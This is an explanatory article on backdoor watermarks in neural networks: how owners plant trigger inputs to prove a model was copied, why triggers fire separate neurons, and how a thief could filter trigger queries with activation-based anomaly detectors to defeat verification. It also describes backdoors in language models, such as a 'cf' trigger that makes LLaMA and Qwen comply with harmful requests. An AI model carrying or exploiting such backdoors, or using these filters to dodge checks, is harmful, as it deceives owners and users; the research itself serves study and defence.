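# Detecting backdoor watermarks in neural networks, and whether they can be hidden

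## What is a backdoor watermark, and how is it meant to show that a model was copied?

A backdoor watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner of a neural network trains into it so they can recognise copies later. The network handles ordinary inputs as usual. On a small set of secret inputs, called trigger inputs, it gives answers that the owner chose beforehand and that an independently trained network would be unlikely to give. If a competitor's service returns those answers, the owner has evidence that the service runs on a copy.

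Networks are expensive to train and easy to steal. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, mention insiders who leak a model, customers who resell it and outsiders who rebuild it by sending it queries. A watermark does not prevent any of these. *T2S* (2026), which proposes a mark meant to survive copying through queries, describes watermarking as a passive defence that comes into play after the theft. The owner must also add the watermark before the model leaks, a limitation that *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) stresses. Text watermarking has a different purpose, which is to mark the sentences a language model writes so that others can tell a machine wrote them.

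### A small image classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A common test case is reading handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and the ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) trained a deliberately simple network on this task. It has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, so it is small enough to describe in full.

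An image enters as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These go to the layer of 32 neurons. A neuron is a short calculation: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes on the result. In a ReLU neuron, a very common type, any negative result becomes zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

Here the x's are the pixels, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The number a is the neuron's activation for that image, and the neuron "fires" when a is above zero. The list of 32 activations is the layer's representation of the image. Two 1s in different handwriting may differ in many pixels and still have similar representations. A final layer turns the 32 activations into ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Bigger classifiers stack many such layers,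 each with its own representation of the input.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. If every pixel feeds every neuron, this network has 25,450 of them. To set their values, the training program repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the labels, and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true, so if the trainer includes a few odd images with false labels, a network with spare capacity learns those too.

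### From marks in the weights to marks in the answers

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first watermark for a neural network, which stored a string of bits in the parameters instead of using false labels. An extra term in the loss pushed the weights of one layer towards values that encode the string during training. To read the string, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged weights by a secret matrix and takes each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0. In the best version, a 256-bit mark did not measurably increase the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it.

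But reading the bits requires access to the copied model's parameters, which security researchers call white-box access. A thief who sells answers over the internet has no reason to grant it, so the owner of the original will usually have only black-box access, which means they can send queries and see the outputs.

In 2018 two groups moved the watermark into the model's answers. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers on 100 abstract pictures, each given a random class; one swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) at IBM, in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, tried three ways of making trigger inputs. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a patent by four members of that team, gives an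 example of each. The owner can print the word "TEST" across photographs of cars and label them "airplane", give that same label to an image unrelated to the model's task, such as a handwritten "1", or cover a photograph with a fixed pattern of noise.

Both groups borrowed the technique from attackers. A malicious backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a network during training. Hitaj and Mancini give the example of a sticky note on a speed-limit sign that makes a self-driving car read the limit as 90 miles per hour. An attacker usually needs the trigger to work on inputs the network has never seen, whereas an owner can check for the watermark using the same images used in training. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) still lists backdoors as one of the two main approaches to black-box watermarking, along with editing facts into a finished model.

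### The life of a watermark

To watermark the digit reader, its owner takes some handwritten 1s, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of each, and labels them "7". The 1 is the source class and the 7 is the target class. Unmarked 1s stay in the training data with their true label, so the network can fit both sets of labels only if its answer depends on the square.

Next the owner trains the network on the ordinary and stamped digits together. The stamped digits need only a small share of the training. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch, the group of images processed before each adjustment of the parameters. Both new networks and networks that had already finished their ordinary training learned the watermark this way. A CIFAR-10 network that had never seen the triggers gave the owner's answer on 7.0% of them, while a network trained with them from the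 start gave it on 100%. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.42% for the unmarked network and 93.81% for the marked one. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the unmarked network gave the owner's answer on 1.0% of the triggers and the marked one on 100%, while ordinary accuracy was 74.01% for the unmarked network and 73.67% for the marked one.

These percentages are watermark success rates, meaning the share of trigger inputs on which a model gives the owner's chosen answer. Adi and colleagues did not subtract the unmarked network's rate from them.

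After training, the owner keeps the stamped images secret, because anyone who gets them can retrain a stolen copy to answer differently. A trigger set therefore loses most of its value once the owner has shown it to the other side. Adi and colleagues intend the owner to show the triggers to a trusted judge, and they have the owner lodge a sealed record of them in advance so that nobody can make them up afterwards.

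Later, a suspicious digit-reading service appears. The owner sends it the stamped 1s, counts how many it reads as 7s, and compares that count with what models trained independently for the same task would return. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) sets two basic conditions for any such scheme. The watermark must not harm the model's accuracy, and the marked model must do far better on the triggers than an unmarked one. The suspect model need not get every trigger right, since a thief may have altered the copy a little.

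Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested the whole procedure on MNIST and three other data sets. They mainly studied a lightweight kind of classifier that compares long vectors, and included conventional neural networks for reference. Their triggers were 50 artificial inputs with random labels (on MNIST, simple geometric patterns), repeated in training until they amounted to 1% of the ordinary data. With ten classes, an unrelated model should match about five of the 50 labels by chance, and eleven matches were enough to support a claim at the 1% significance level. Models that had learned the mark averaged between 47.7 and 50 matches. One very simple classifier, which passes over the training data only once, failed to learn it and stayed near chance, with 3.0 to 7.7 matches, so an owner has to check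 that the mark works before releasing the model.

With random labels, it is easy to calculate how often an unrelated network would match by luck. With the stamped 1s, an unrelated digit reader should nearly always answer 1 despite the speck in the corner, so each 7 from the suspect is stronger evidence of copying. But some people write a 1 that looks like a 7, and if the owner stamped many of those, unrelated networks would answer 7 as well. Jia and colleagues ask for a target class that an unmarked model would hardly ever confuse with the source class. The digits 1 and 7 fall slightly short of that standard, so the owner should measure how often several unrelated networks answer 7 before accusing anyone.

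### What the thief holds and what the owner sees

A thief can steal the digit reader in two ways. The first is to copy its parameters, through an insider, malware or a customer who breaks the licence. The copy has all 25,450 parameters, so it includes the watermark unless the thief changes something.

The alternative is model extraction, in which the thief sends digit images to the owner's service, records the answers and trains a new network on them. The thief never has the original parameters, and the new network behaves much the same with different ones. Because the images are ordinary digits without white squares, the secret answers may never appear in the thief's training data. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, warns that an extracted copy is not guaranteed to carry the watermark. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects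 models from theft and sabotage* lists extraction among the cases that IBM's method could not handle. Poursiami and colleagues found that extraction removed their watermark from every family of model they tested, including neural networks. Jia and colleagues proposed entangled training to address this weakness.

However the thief got the model, the copy runs on the thief's machine. For each query, the thief can inspect the 784 pixels, all 32 activations and the ten scores before deciding what to send back. The owner sees only a single digit. The owner's one advantage is knowing which images are triggers.

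Researchers usually assume that the thief knows a good deal more, since a watermark that only works against uninformed thieves is of little use. In Jia and colleagues' threat model (their assumptions about what the adversary can do and wants), the thief knows the network's architecture, has the training images without their labels, and knows that the owner uses watermarks. The thief does not know the trigger or the settings of the watermarking procedure. The thief also wants a copy that works well enough to attract customers, which rules out changes that would make it misread ordinary digits.

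### Three things called detection

The literature uses "detection" for three separate activities, by different people with different information.

An owner detects the watermark in a suspected copy by sending trigger inputs and counting matches. "Verification" is the clearer word for this.

An outsider may also try to find out whether a model carries a watermark, without knowing any of the triggers. Boenisch's list of requirements for a good watermark includes secrecy, meaning that unauthorised parties should not be able to detect its presence, and Ngo and colleagues list much the same property under "security". A thief who learns that a model is watermarked knows that there is something to remove, though not yet what it is. Jia and colleagues assume from the outset that the thief knows the model is watermarked.

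A thief who runs a copied model may also try to recognise trigger inputs as they arrive. The thief does not need to know that the model is watermarked, because an abstract picture sent to a service that reads digits is suspicious in any case.

Recognising trigger queries matters most when the owner can only send queries, because the thief can then defeat the test without removing the watermark. In Hitaj and Mancini's attack, the thief places a detector in front of the stolen network. Queries that look normal go through to the network. When the detector flags a query as a likely trigger, the service returns a random class, since refusing to answer might alert the owner. This query filtering differs from watermark removal, in which the thief changes the network's parameters until it no longer gives the secret answers.

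With ten classes, a random answer matches the owner's one time in ten. If a perfect filter caught the 50 triggers used by Poursiami and colleagues and the stolen model answered them at random, the expected number of matches would fall from nearly 50 to five. That is the score expected of an innocent model, and well below the eleven their test requires. An imperfect filter would make the model less accurate on ordinary digits, because each one flagged by mistake also gets a random answer, which is wrong nine times in ten. The thief therefore needs a property that cleanly separates trigger inputs from all others. A thief who knew to look for the white square could use that. A thief who doesn't know what the trigger looks like may be able to use the model's activations, because trigger inputs tend to make different neurons fire.

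## Why do trigger inputs make different neurons fire?

To compare how a network responds to two kinds of input, researchers can count how often each neuron fires. A neuron's firing frequency is the share of inputs in a set on which its activation is above zero. For neuron i and a set S of inputs, it is

fᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[aᵢ(x) > 0]

The sum runs over every input x in S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation for x. The bracketed term equals 1 when the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. A neuron that fires on 180 of 200 stamped digits has a firing frequency of 0.9 on that set.

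### The 32-neuron experiment

After watermarking their small digit reader with the white square, Jia and colleagues compared 32 neuron firing frequencies for ordinary digits with those for stamped ones. Different neurons fired for the stamped digits, and fewer fired overall, which they suggest is probably because spotting a white square is easier than telling ten digits apart. They conclude that training had roughly divided the network into two sub-models, one that reads digits and one that recognises the watermark.

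Jia and colleagues then repeated the test on a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image so that it can find the same pattern anywhere. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. They recorded every hidden layer and came to the same conclusion. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues as triggers in another convolutional network, and also found that triggers and ordinary images activated separate groups of neurons.

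Some of this contrast could arise without a watermark. An abstract swirl looks nothing like a photograph of a car, so it might activate unusual neurons in an unmarked network too. If the triggers are all stamped 1s, a fair comparison would be with plain 1s (and with plain 7s, if 7 is the target class), because a set of only 1s would probably make fewer neurons fire than a mixture of all ten digits.

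*UNIT* (2024), a study of malicious backdoors, included a control for the trigger's appearance. It compared neuron activations for 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 photographs in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in a network without a backdoor, but in backdoored networks the triggered images produced much higher values. The gap therefore came from the training, not the trigger's appearance. However, the comparison covered only neurons that the researchers had already identified as responsible for the backdoor, where the gap should be widest.

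*UNIT* also plotted individual images. A firing frequency is an average, but it may reveal little about a single query. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of triggers and 20% of ordinary digits, and ten of every 10,000 queries are triggers. The neuron will fire on about six triggers and 1,998 ordinary digits, so its firing is very weak evidence that a query is a trigger. Several neurons together may give a much better indication, depending on which ones fire on the same input. Two neurons that each fire on half the triggers might always fire together or never do so, and a plot of firing frequencies would look the same either way. Such a plot also doesn't show how strongly a neuron fires.

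### A toy network that loses its watermark

Jia and colleagues also built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In ordinary inputs, both numbers are between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The watermark requires the network to answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, whatever x₁ is.

The network has three ReLU neurons. Writing R(x) for max(0, x), it computes

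z = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 when z is above zero. (The original passes z through a sigmoid, a function that turns it into a number between 0 and 1, but this does not change which answer wins.)

| Input | First neuron, R(x₁) | Second neuron, R(x₂) | Third neuron, R(x₂ + 2) | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ + 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Trigger (x₂ = −1) | x₁ | 0 | 1 | x₁ |

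On ordinary inputs, z is above zero exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 1, so the network does its task. On triggers, z equals x₁, which is positive, so the network outputs 1 as the owner intended. The watermark needs the third neuron, but that neuron also fires on every ordinary input. The only difference in firing is that the second neuron does not fire on triggers.

Suppose a thief now extracts this network using only ordinary inputs. The copy that Jia and colleagues obtained computes

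z = 0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1

For the ordinary input (0.8, 0.5), the original gives z = 0.3 and the copy gives about 0.31, so both output 1. For the trigger (0.8, −1), the original gives 0.8 and the copy gives about −0.23, so the original outputs 1 and the copy outputs 0. Even with x₁ at its maximum of 1, the copy reaches only −0.04 on a trigger. The copy therefore lacks the watermark, although it does the ordinary task almost perfectly.

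If the third neuron has weight c, the second has weight 1 − c, and the constant is −2c − 1, then the c's cancel on ordinary inputs and z is x₁ + x₂ − 1 for any c. On triggers, z is x₁ − c − 1. The original network has c = −1, which produces the watermark. A network with c = 0 gives the same output on every ordinary input but has no watermark. Ordinary queries therefore provide no information about c, and nothing in the thief's training favors the owner's value.

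Jia and colleagues set the original network's weights by hand, so the example isn't evidence that training would produce such a network. But it shows that a watermark can share a neuron with the task and still be missing from an extracted copy. Poursiami and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their watermarks failed. Their extracted copies agreed closely with the originals on ordinary data, but the thief's queries never included inputs from the region where the triggers lay.

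### Why training keeps the two tasks apart

A network can learn a watermark without losing accuracy only if it has capacity to spare. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of malicious backdoors, describes how an attacker with unlimited room might use three networks. One would classify ordinary digits, another would give the false labels, and the third would detect the trigger and choose between their outputs. A real attacker has to fit all this into one network of the usual size. In the *BadNets* experiments, a digit classifier with an unchanged architecture learned the backdoor, and its error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's.

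The trigger is also much easier to learn than the task. Handwritten 7s vary a great deal, while the white square is the same every time, so a few neurons are enough to link it to the owner's answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, made this preference for simple routes visible. They attached a two-layer shortcut to a deeper image classifier, running straight from the image to the final layer, and averaged the predictions of the two branches. Under five different backdoor attacks, the shortcut learned the backdoor better than the deep branch in the early rounds of training, and learned the ordinary task less well. After a single pass through the data, most triggered images formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's representations. In the deep branch they were more scattered, often near images of their true class. By the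 researchers' analysis, triggered images produce much larger gradients in the shortcut than in the deep branch. (The gradient is the signal that tells training how to adjust each parameter.)

Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using separate neurons for triggers. The loss depends only on the final scores, so a network that recognises the square with three dedicated neurons does as well as one that spreads the job across all 32. ReLU neurons may also help to preserve a division once it has formed. When a ReLU neuron is silent on an input, that input sends no gradient through it and does not change its weights. Ordinary digits therefore cannot adjust neurons that fire only for the square. In the toy network, triggers could not train the second neuron. Jia and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that watermark data would update only the third, because the first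 neuron also fires whenever x₁ is above zero. Their entangled training discourages the division by adding a term to the loss that rewards similar representations.

### Dormant neurons in larger image classifiers

*BadNets* had reported separate neurons for triggers three years before the 32-neuron experiment. In its digit classifiers, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner. A larger network for detecting traffic signs had no such filters in its first layer, perhaps because the signs and the trigger stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

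Those neurons were partly responsible for the backdoor's effect. The researchers multiplied the input weights of the three groups by 20 and then retrained the final layers of the network on Swedish signs. Compared with a network retrained without that boost, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, which made the attack more effective. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

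Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron "dormant" when its output is zero. They found neurons that were dormant on ordinary inputs but active on triggers in two more networks. One was a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, and the other was a speech recogniser that misidentified spoken digits when a noise pattern was present. They then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs. The first removals had no effect, the next weakened the backdoor, and only later ones reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. By the time that accuracy had fallen by about 4%, the face backdoor's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0%. The traffic-sign backdoor's success rate dropped only from 98% to 35%, so part of it must have relied on neurons that ordinary signs also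 activated.

A later paper on image classifiers, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), points out that the dormant-neuron finding came from networks trained with a single set of choices, such as the learning rate and the starting weights. With other choices, the same sunglasses backdoor ended up in neurons that ordinary faces also activated. Liu and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker could deliberately put both behaviours into the same neurons. Training therefore often produces two separate sub-models, but an owner can't tell whether it has done so without inspecting the network.

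A less demanding claim holds up better: a given trigger changes the activations of roughly the same neurons whichever image carries it, whether or not those neurons were dormant before. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) found large differences between ordinary and triggered inputs in both how often and how strongly neurons fired, across several backdoored models. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a measure that does not depend on dormancy at all. For each neuron they take the activation with the trigger, subtract the activation for the same image without it, and average over many images:

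TACᵢ = average over x of [aᵢ(x with trigger) − aᵢ(x)]

Measuring trigger-activated change (TAC) requires the trigger, which a thief does not have. Researchers have tried substitutes, including searching for neurons that are inactive on ordinary data, but these often pick out the wrong neurons.

The network's earlier training also matters. Zhu and colleagues put the same kind of backdoor into two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In a network that had already learned to classify a large photograph collection, triggered images gathered in a fairly isolated region of the representation. In a network trained from scratch, they were thoroughly mixed with ordinary images. This mixing seems to conflict with *UNIT*, which found a wide gap in the same architecture on the same photographs, possibly because *UNIT* looked at selected neurons while Zhu and colleagues mapped the whole representation in two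 dimensions, where a large change in a few neurons could easily be missed.

False labels may also encourage a network to use separate neurons for trigger inputs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, and planted triggers without changing any labels. The backdoor used neurons that also processed ordinary inputs, and removing the least active neurons did not reliably weaken it.

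### Separate circuits in language models

Results from large language models are also mixed. *SafeSeek* (2026) searched versions of LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen-3 for a circuit, meaning a small set of components that could produce a backdoor's behaviour by itself. In one case, the characters "cf" made the model comply with harmful requests. The circuit alone reproduced this attack more than 90% of the time. With the circuit removed, the attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time in LLaMA and 6.3% in Qwen. These results roughly fit the idea that a backdoored network contains two sub-models.

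Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found much more sharing. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless triggers during the initial training. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers examined attention heads, which carry information between words. They ran the model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the new language became. A similar test without triggers identified the heads that normally set the output language. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both tests, far more than expected by chance.

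The two signals can still differ when they use the same heads. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a follow-up study of this kind of trigger, found that the trigger's signal travels through the network in directions that the model's normal language processing does not disturb. A component can therefore take part in both behaviours while its activations still distinguish them. Similarly, the third neuron of the toy network fires on every input but outputs 1 on triggers and at least 2 on ordinary inputs.

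*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the Gaperon models' activations into simpler features and found that some responded to the trigger even though altering them gave no useful control over the output. A network can therefore detect a trigger in one part and produce the triggered response in another, so a thief who only wants to filter queries just needs to find the part that detects the trigger.

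## How can a thief recognise a trigger query?

A thief has the stolen network, the incoming queries and a stock of ordinary inputs, such as public images for the same task or old customer queries, but usually no example of a trigger. Without labelled samples of both kinds to compare, a detection program has to learn what ordinary inputs look like inside the network and flag any query that looks different. This is called anomaly detection, and many standard tools exist for it.

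### A detector built from firing frequencies

Firing frequencies are enough for a simple detector. The thief runs the ordinary inputs through the network and records the firing frequency pᵢ of each neuron i. For each new query, the thief notes which neurons fire and computes

score = −Σ [sᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where sᵢ is 1 if neuron i fires on the query and 0 if it does not. A neuron adds little to the score when it does what it usually does, and a lot when it does something rare. If neurons fired independently of one another, the score would be the negative logarithm of the probability that an ordinary input produces exactly this on/off pattern.

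As an illustration, take five invented neurons and assume that they are independent:

| Firing frequency p | Added to the score if the neuron fires | Added if it stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

A query that fires only the first two neurons scores about 1.7, while one that fires only the last two scores about 10.6, meaning its pattern is roughly 7,300 times less likely. To choose a cut-off, the thief can set aside some ordinary inputs, score them, and pick a value that only 1% of them exceed.

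Real neurons are not independent, so the score can be too high or too low. Suppose the fourth and fifth neurons respond to the bar that some people draw across a 7, and the fifth never fires without the fourth. They then fire together on 1% of ordinary digits, compared with the 0.02% that independence implies, and a customer who crosses their 7s looks much more suspicious than they should. Or suppose the first and third neurons both fire often but never on the same ordinary digit. A trigger that fires only those two should look very suspicious, but it scores only about 2.2.

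Neurons that never fire on the thief's sample need a correction, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A common fix is to count one extra firing and one extra non-firing for every neuron. After 1,000 ordinary images, a neuron that has never fired then has a p of about 0.001 and adds 6.9 to the score of any query that fires it. The thief can also estimate the frequencies separately for each answer the network gives. Since the marked digit reader classifies a stamped 1 as a 7, the detector would compare it with ordinary 7s, and the firing of neurons that normally respond to 1s would be unusual too.

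In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) describe a closely related detector that does not assume independence. They wanted to warn a self-driving car when its network receives an input unlike its training data. For each class, their monitor stores every on/off pattern that correctly classified training images produced in one late layer. It flags a query if its pattern differs from every stored one in more than γ neurons, where the user sets γ. On MNIST, with a layer of 40 neurons, the monitor flagged 7.66% of ordinary images at γ = 0, 2.01% at γ = 1 and 0.6% at γ = 2. On German traffic signs, a monitor for stop signs flagged more, with 32.92% of images at γ = 0 and 4.58% at γ = 3. They did not test triggers, so these figures measure only false alarms. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026)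 uses the same count of differing neurons to group similar inputs.

### Distances and random cuts

On/off patterns don't record how strongly each neuron fires. Two general-purpose methods use the full activations. After preparing either method with ordinary data, the thief can use it to check a single query.

Local Outlier Factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2000, checks whether a query lies in an unusually empty spot. It finds the k ordinary representations nearest to the query x and estimates how crowded that spot is:

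density(x) = 1 / average over the k neighbours o of max(d(x, o), dₖ(o))

Here d(x, o) is the distance from the query x to a neighbour o, and dₖ(o) is the distance from o to its own kth nearest neighbour. Taking the larger of the two keeps tiny distances from producing enormous densities. The factor is the average density at the neighbours divided by the density at x. If a query is 6 units from its neighbours and they are 2 units from theirs, the factor is about 3. If the neighbours are also 6 units from theirs, perhaps because people write that digit in many ways, the factor is about 1 and the query passes.

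Isolation Forest relies on the fact that an unusual point is easy to separate from the rest. The method takes a small random sample of ordinary representations, picks a neuron at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that neuron's lowest and highest activations. It splits each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the splitting reaches a set depth. The result is a tree, and the method builds many of them. A query follows the cuts down each tree, and a short path means that few cuts were enough to isolate it. With h as the average path length over all the trees, the score is

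s = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the path length to expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. An average path of 10.2 cuts gives 0.5, and a path of 5 cuts gives about 0.71. One weakness matters here. If a neuron is silent on every image in a tree's sample, there is no range to cut, so the tree can't notice a trigger that differs only in that neuron.

When Jia and colleagues applied both methods to the last hidden layer of networks with entangled watermarks, each flagged more than 90% of the triggers. Both consistently worked better on hidden layers than on the images.

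### Borrowing from backdoor defences

Most research on recognising triggers concerns malicious backdoors, where the person running the network is the victim. The victim has bought a model or trained one on untrusted data, and wants to stop harmful queries. Like a thief, the victim has the network's parameters and some clean data but doesn't know the triggers, so a thief can use the same defences to avoid being caught.

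Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, built a detector that uses how neurons activate together. Suppose ordinary inputs of one class activate two neurons at either (2, 0) or (0, 2), equally often, and a trigger activates them at (1, 1). The trigger is exactly at the class average, so a test that measures distance from the average can't detect it. But the product of the two activations is 0 for every ordinary input and 1 for the trigger.

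Beatrix computes such products for every pair of channels in a convolutional layer, a channel being the grid of activations that one filter produces. With v as a matrix that has one row per channel and one column per position in the image, the products form the Gram matrix

G = v vᵀ

The method also computes higher-order versions by raising the activations to a power p, multiplying them, and taking the pth root. These give strong activations more weight. From about 30 ordinary images per class, the method calculates each entry's median and median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few odd images barely affect. It then compares each query with the statistics for the class the network predicts. Any entry within ten of these deviations of the median counts as normal, and the score is the average amount by which entries fall outside those limits. The user might set the cut-off so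 that 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

Ma and colleagues tested the Beatrix detector on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them with triggers that varied from image to image. It caught 99.0% of the triggers, and 95.4% of its alarms were correct. On German traffic signs, both figures were 99.8%. Each check took about 35 millionths of a second, fast enough for a commercial service. Beatrix did worse on text. When the trigger was a machine-written sentence at the end of a comment, it caught 75.2% of triggers while flagging 5% of ordinary comments.

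A more recent detector, *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), follows a query through the whole network. It relies on the observation that a triggered input resembles its true class in early layers and moves towards the target class later. At each layer, it lists the ordinary examples nearest to the query and records the rank of the first one whose class matches the network's final answer. An ordinary 7 should have other 7s close by throughout, but a stamped 1 should have 1s around it at first. A query too far from all the examples, relative to their spread, gets the worst possible rank at that layer. The detector then compares the query's sequence of ranks with those of ordinary inputs.

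The usual measure for such detectors is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random trigger scores higher than a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An earlier version of the method, TED, scored below 0.7 on CIFAR-10 when it had fewer than 100 ordinary examples. Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with only five examples per class, so even a thief with very little data could use their method. They tested only malicious backdoors, not watermarks.

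### Sorting a batch of queries

Two influential methods from 2018 were designed to clean training sets, and they need a batch of inputs. A thief could apply them to a log of past queries, grouped by the network's answer.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network gives a genuine 7 and a 1 stamped with a trigger the same label for different reasons, and that the activations in its last hidden layer should reflect the difference. For all the inputs with one label, they compressed these activations to ten numbers per input. They then used a clustering program to divide the inputs into two groups so that each input's numbers were close to its group's average.

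The program always produces two groups, even when there are no triggers, so the next step is to decide whether the split reflects triggers. One clue is group size. In the experiments, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% triggers typically split 85 to 15. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and mostly 0.13 or higher for classes with triggers, though two of those scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it classified that group. It classified most genuine 7s as 7s, and stamped digits as their source class.

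On MNIST with 10% triggers, clustering the network's activations put 99.97% of images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%, so most of the separation comes from the network's own representation. The method did worse in later tests. Ma and colleagues used it to find which traffic-sign classes contained triggers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 92.5% with fixed triggers to 11.1% with triggers that varied from image to image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images had silhouette scores as high as sets that contained triggers. Subtle triggers can also produce representations that do not separate well. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single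 altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the one direction in which a class varies most. If a class contains a few triggers far from everything else, they stretch the class towards themselves, and that direction tends to point at them. The method subtracts the class's average representation R̄ from each input's representation R(x), finds the direction v of greatest variation (the top singular vector), and scores each input by

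τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The method then removes the inputs with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of triggers the user expects. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, which added 250 or 500 triggers to a class of 5,000 images, this removed all or all but a few of the triggers. The worst case left 57 of 250, in a network that had only partly learned the backdoor. Like clustering, the method failed on raw pixels.

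Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. If triggers make up a share ε of the batch, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the method can separate them whenever

‖μ_ordinary − μ_trigger‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ's are the two groups' average representations. With 5% triggers, the averages need to be about 11σ apart. With 0.1% triggers, the required distance is about 77σ. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the method may succeed at shorter distances, but rare triggers are clearly much harder to find this way. Triggers whose representations lie close to the target class are harder still. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a class of 800 images included 100 such triggers. The method picked out 135 suspects, and for most pairs of source and target class none of them was a trigger.

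Batch methods have another drawback for a thief, who has to answer each query before the batch is complete. By the time clustering finds the triggers, the owner already has the incriminating answers. The thief could still use those triggers to recognise later ones, or analyse each customer's queries separately. Sending 50 triggers in a row from one account makes them easy to find, so an owner is safer mixing them with ordinary queries.

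### Guessed and captured triggers

A thief who can guess what triggers look like can train an ordinary classifier to recognise them. Hitaj and Mancini built such a detector. They assumed that the owner had used abstract pictures as triggers, as Adi and colleagues did, so they collected abstract images online, generated more with a program, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary photographs. They ran all of these through the stolen network with its output layer removed and trained a small three-layer network on the resulting features. Each pass through the data took less than two seconds on a laptop.

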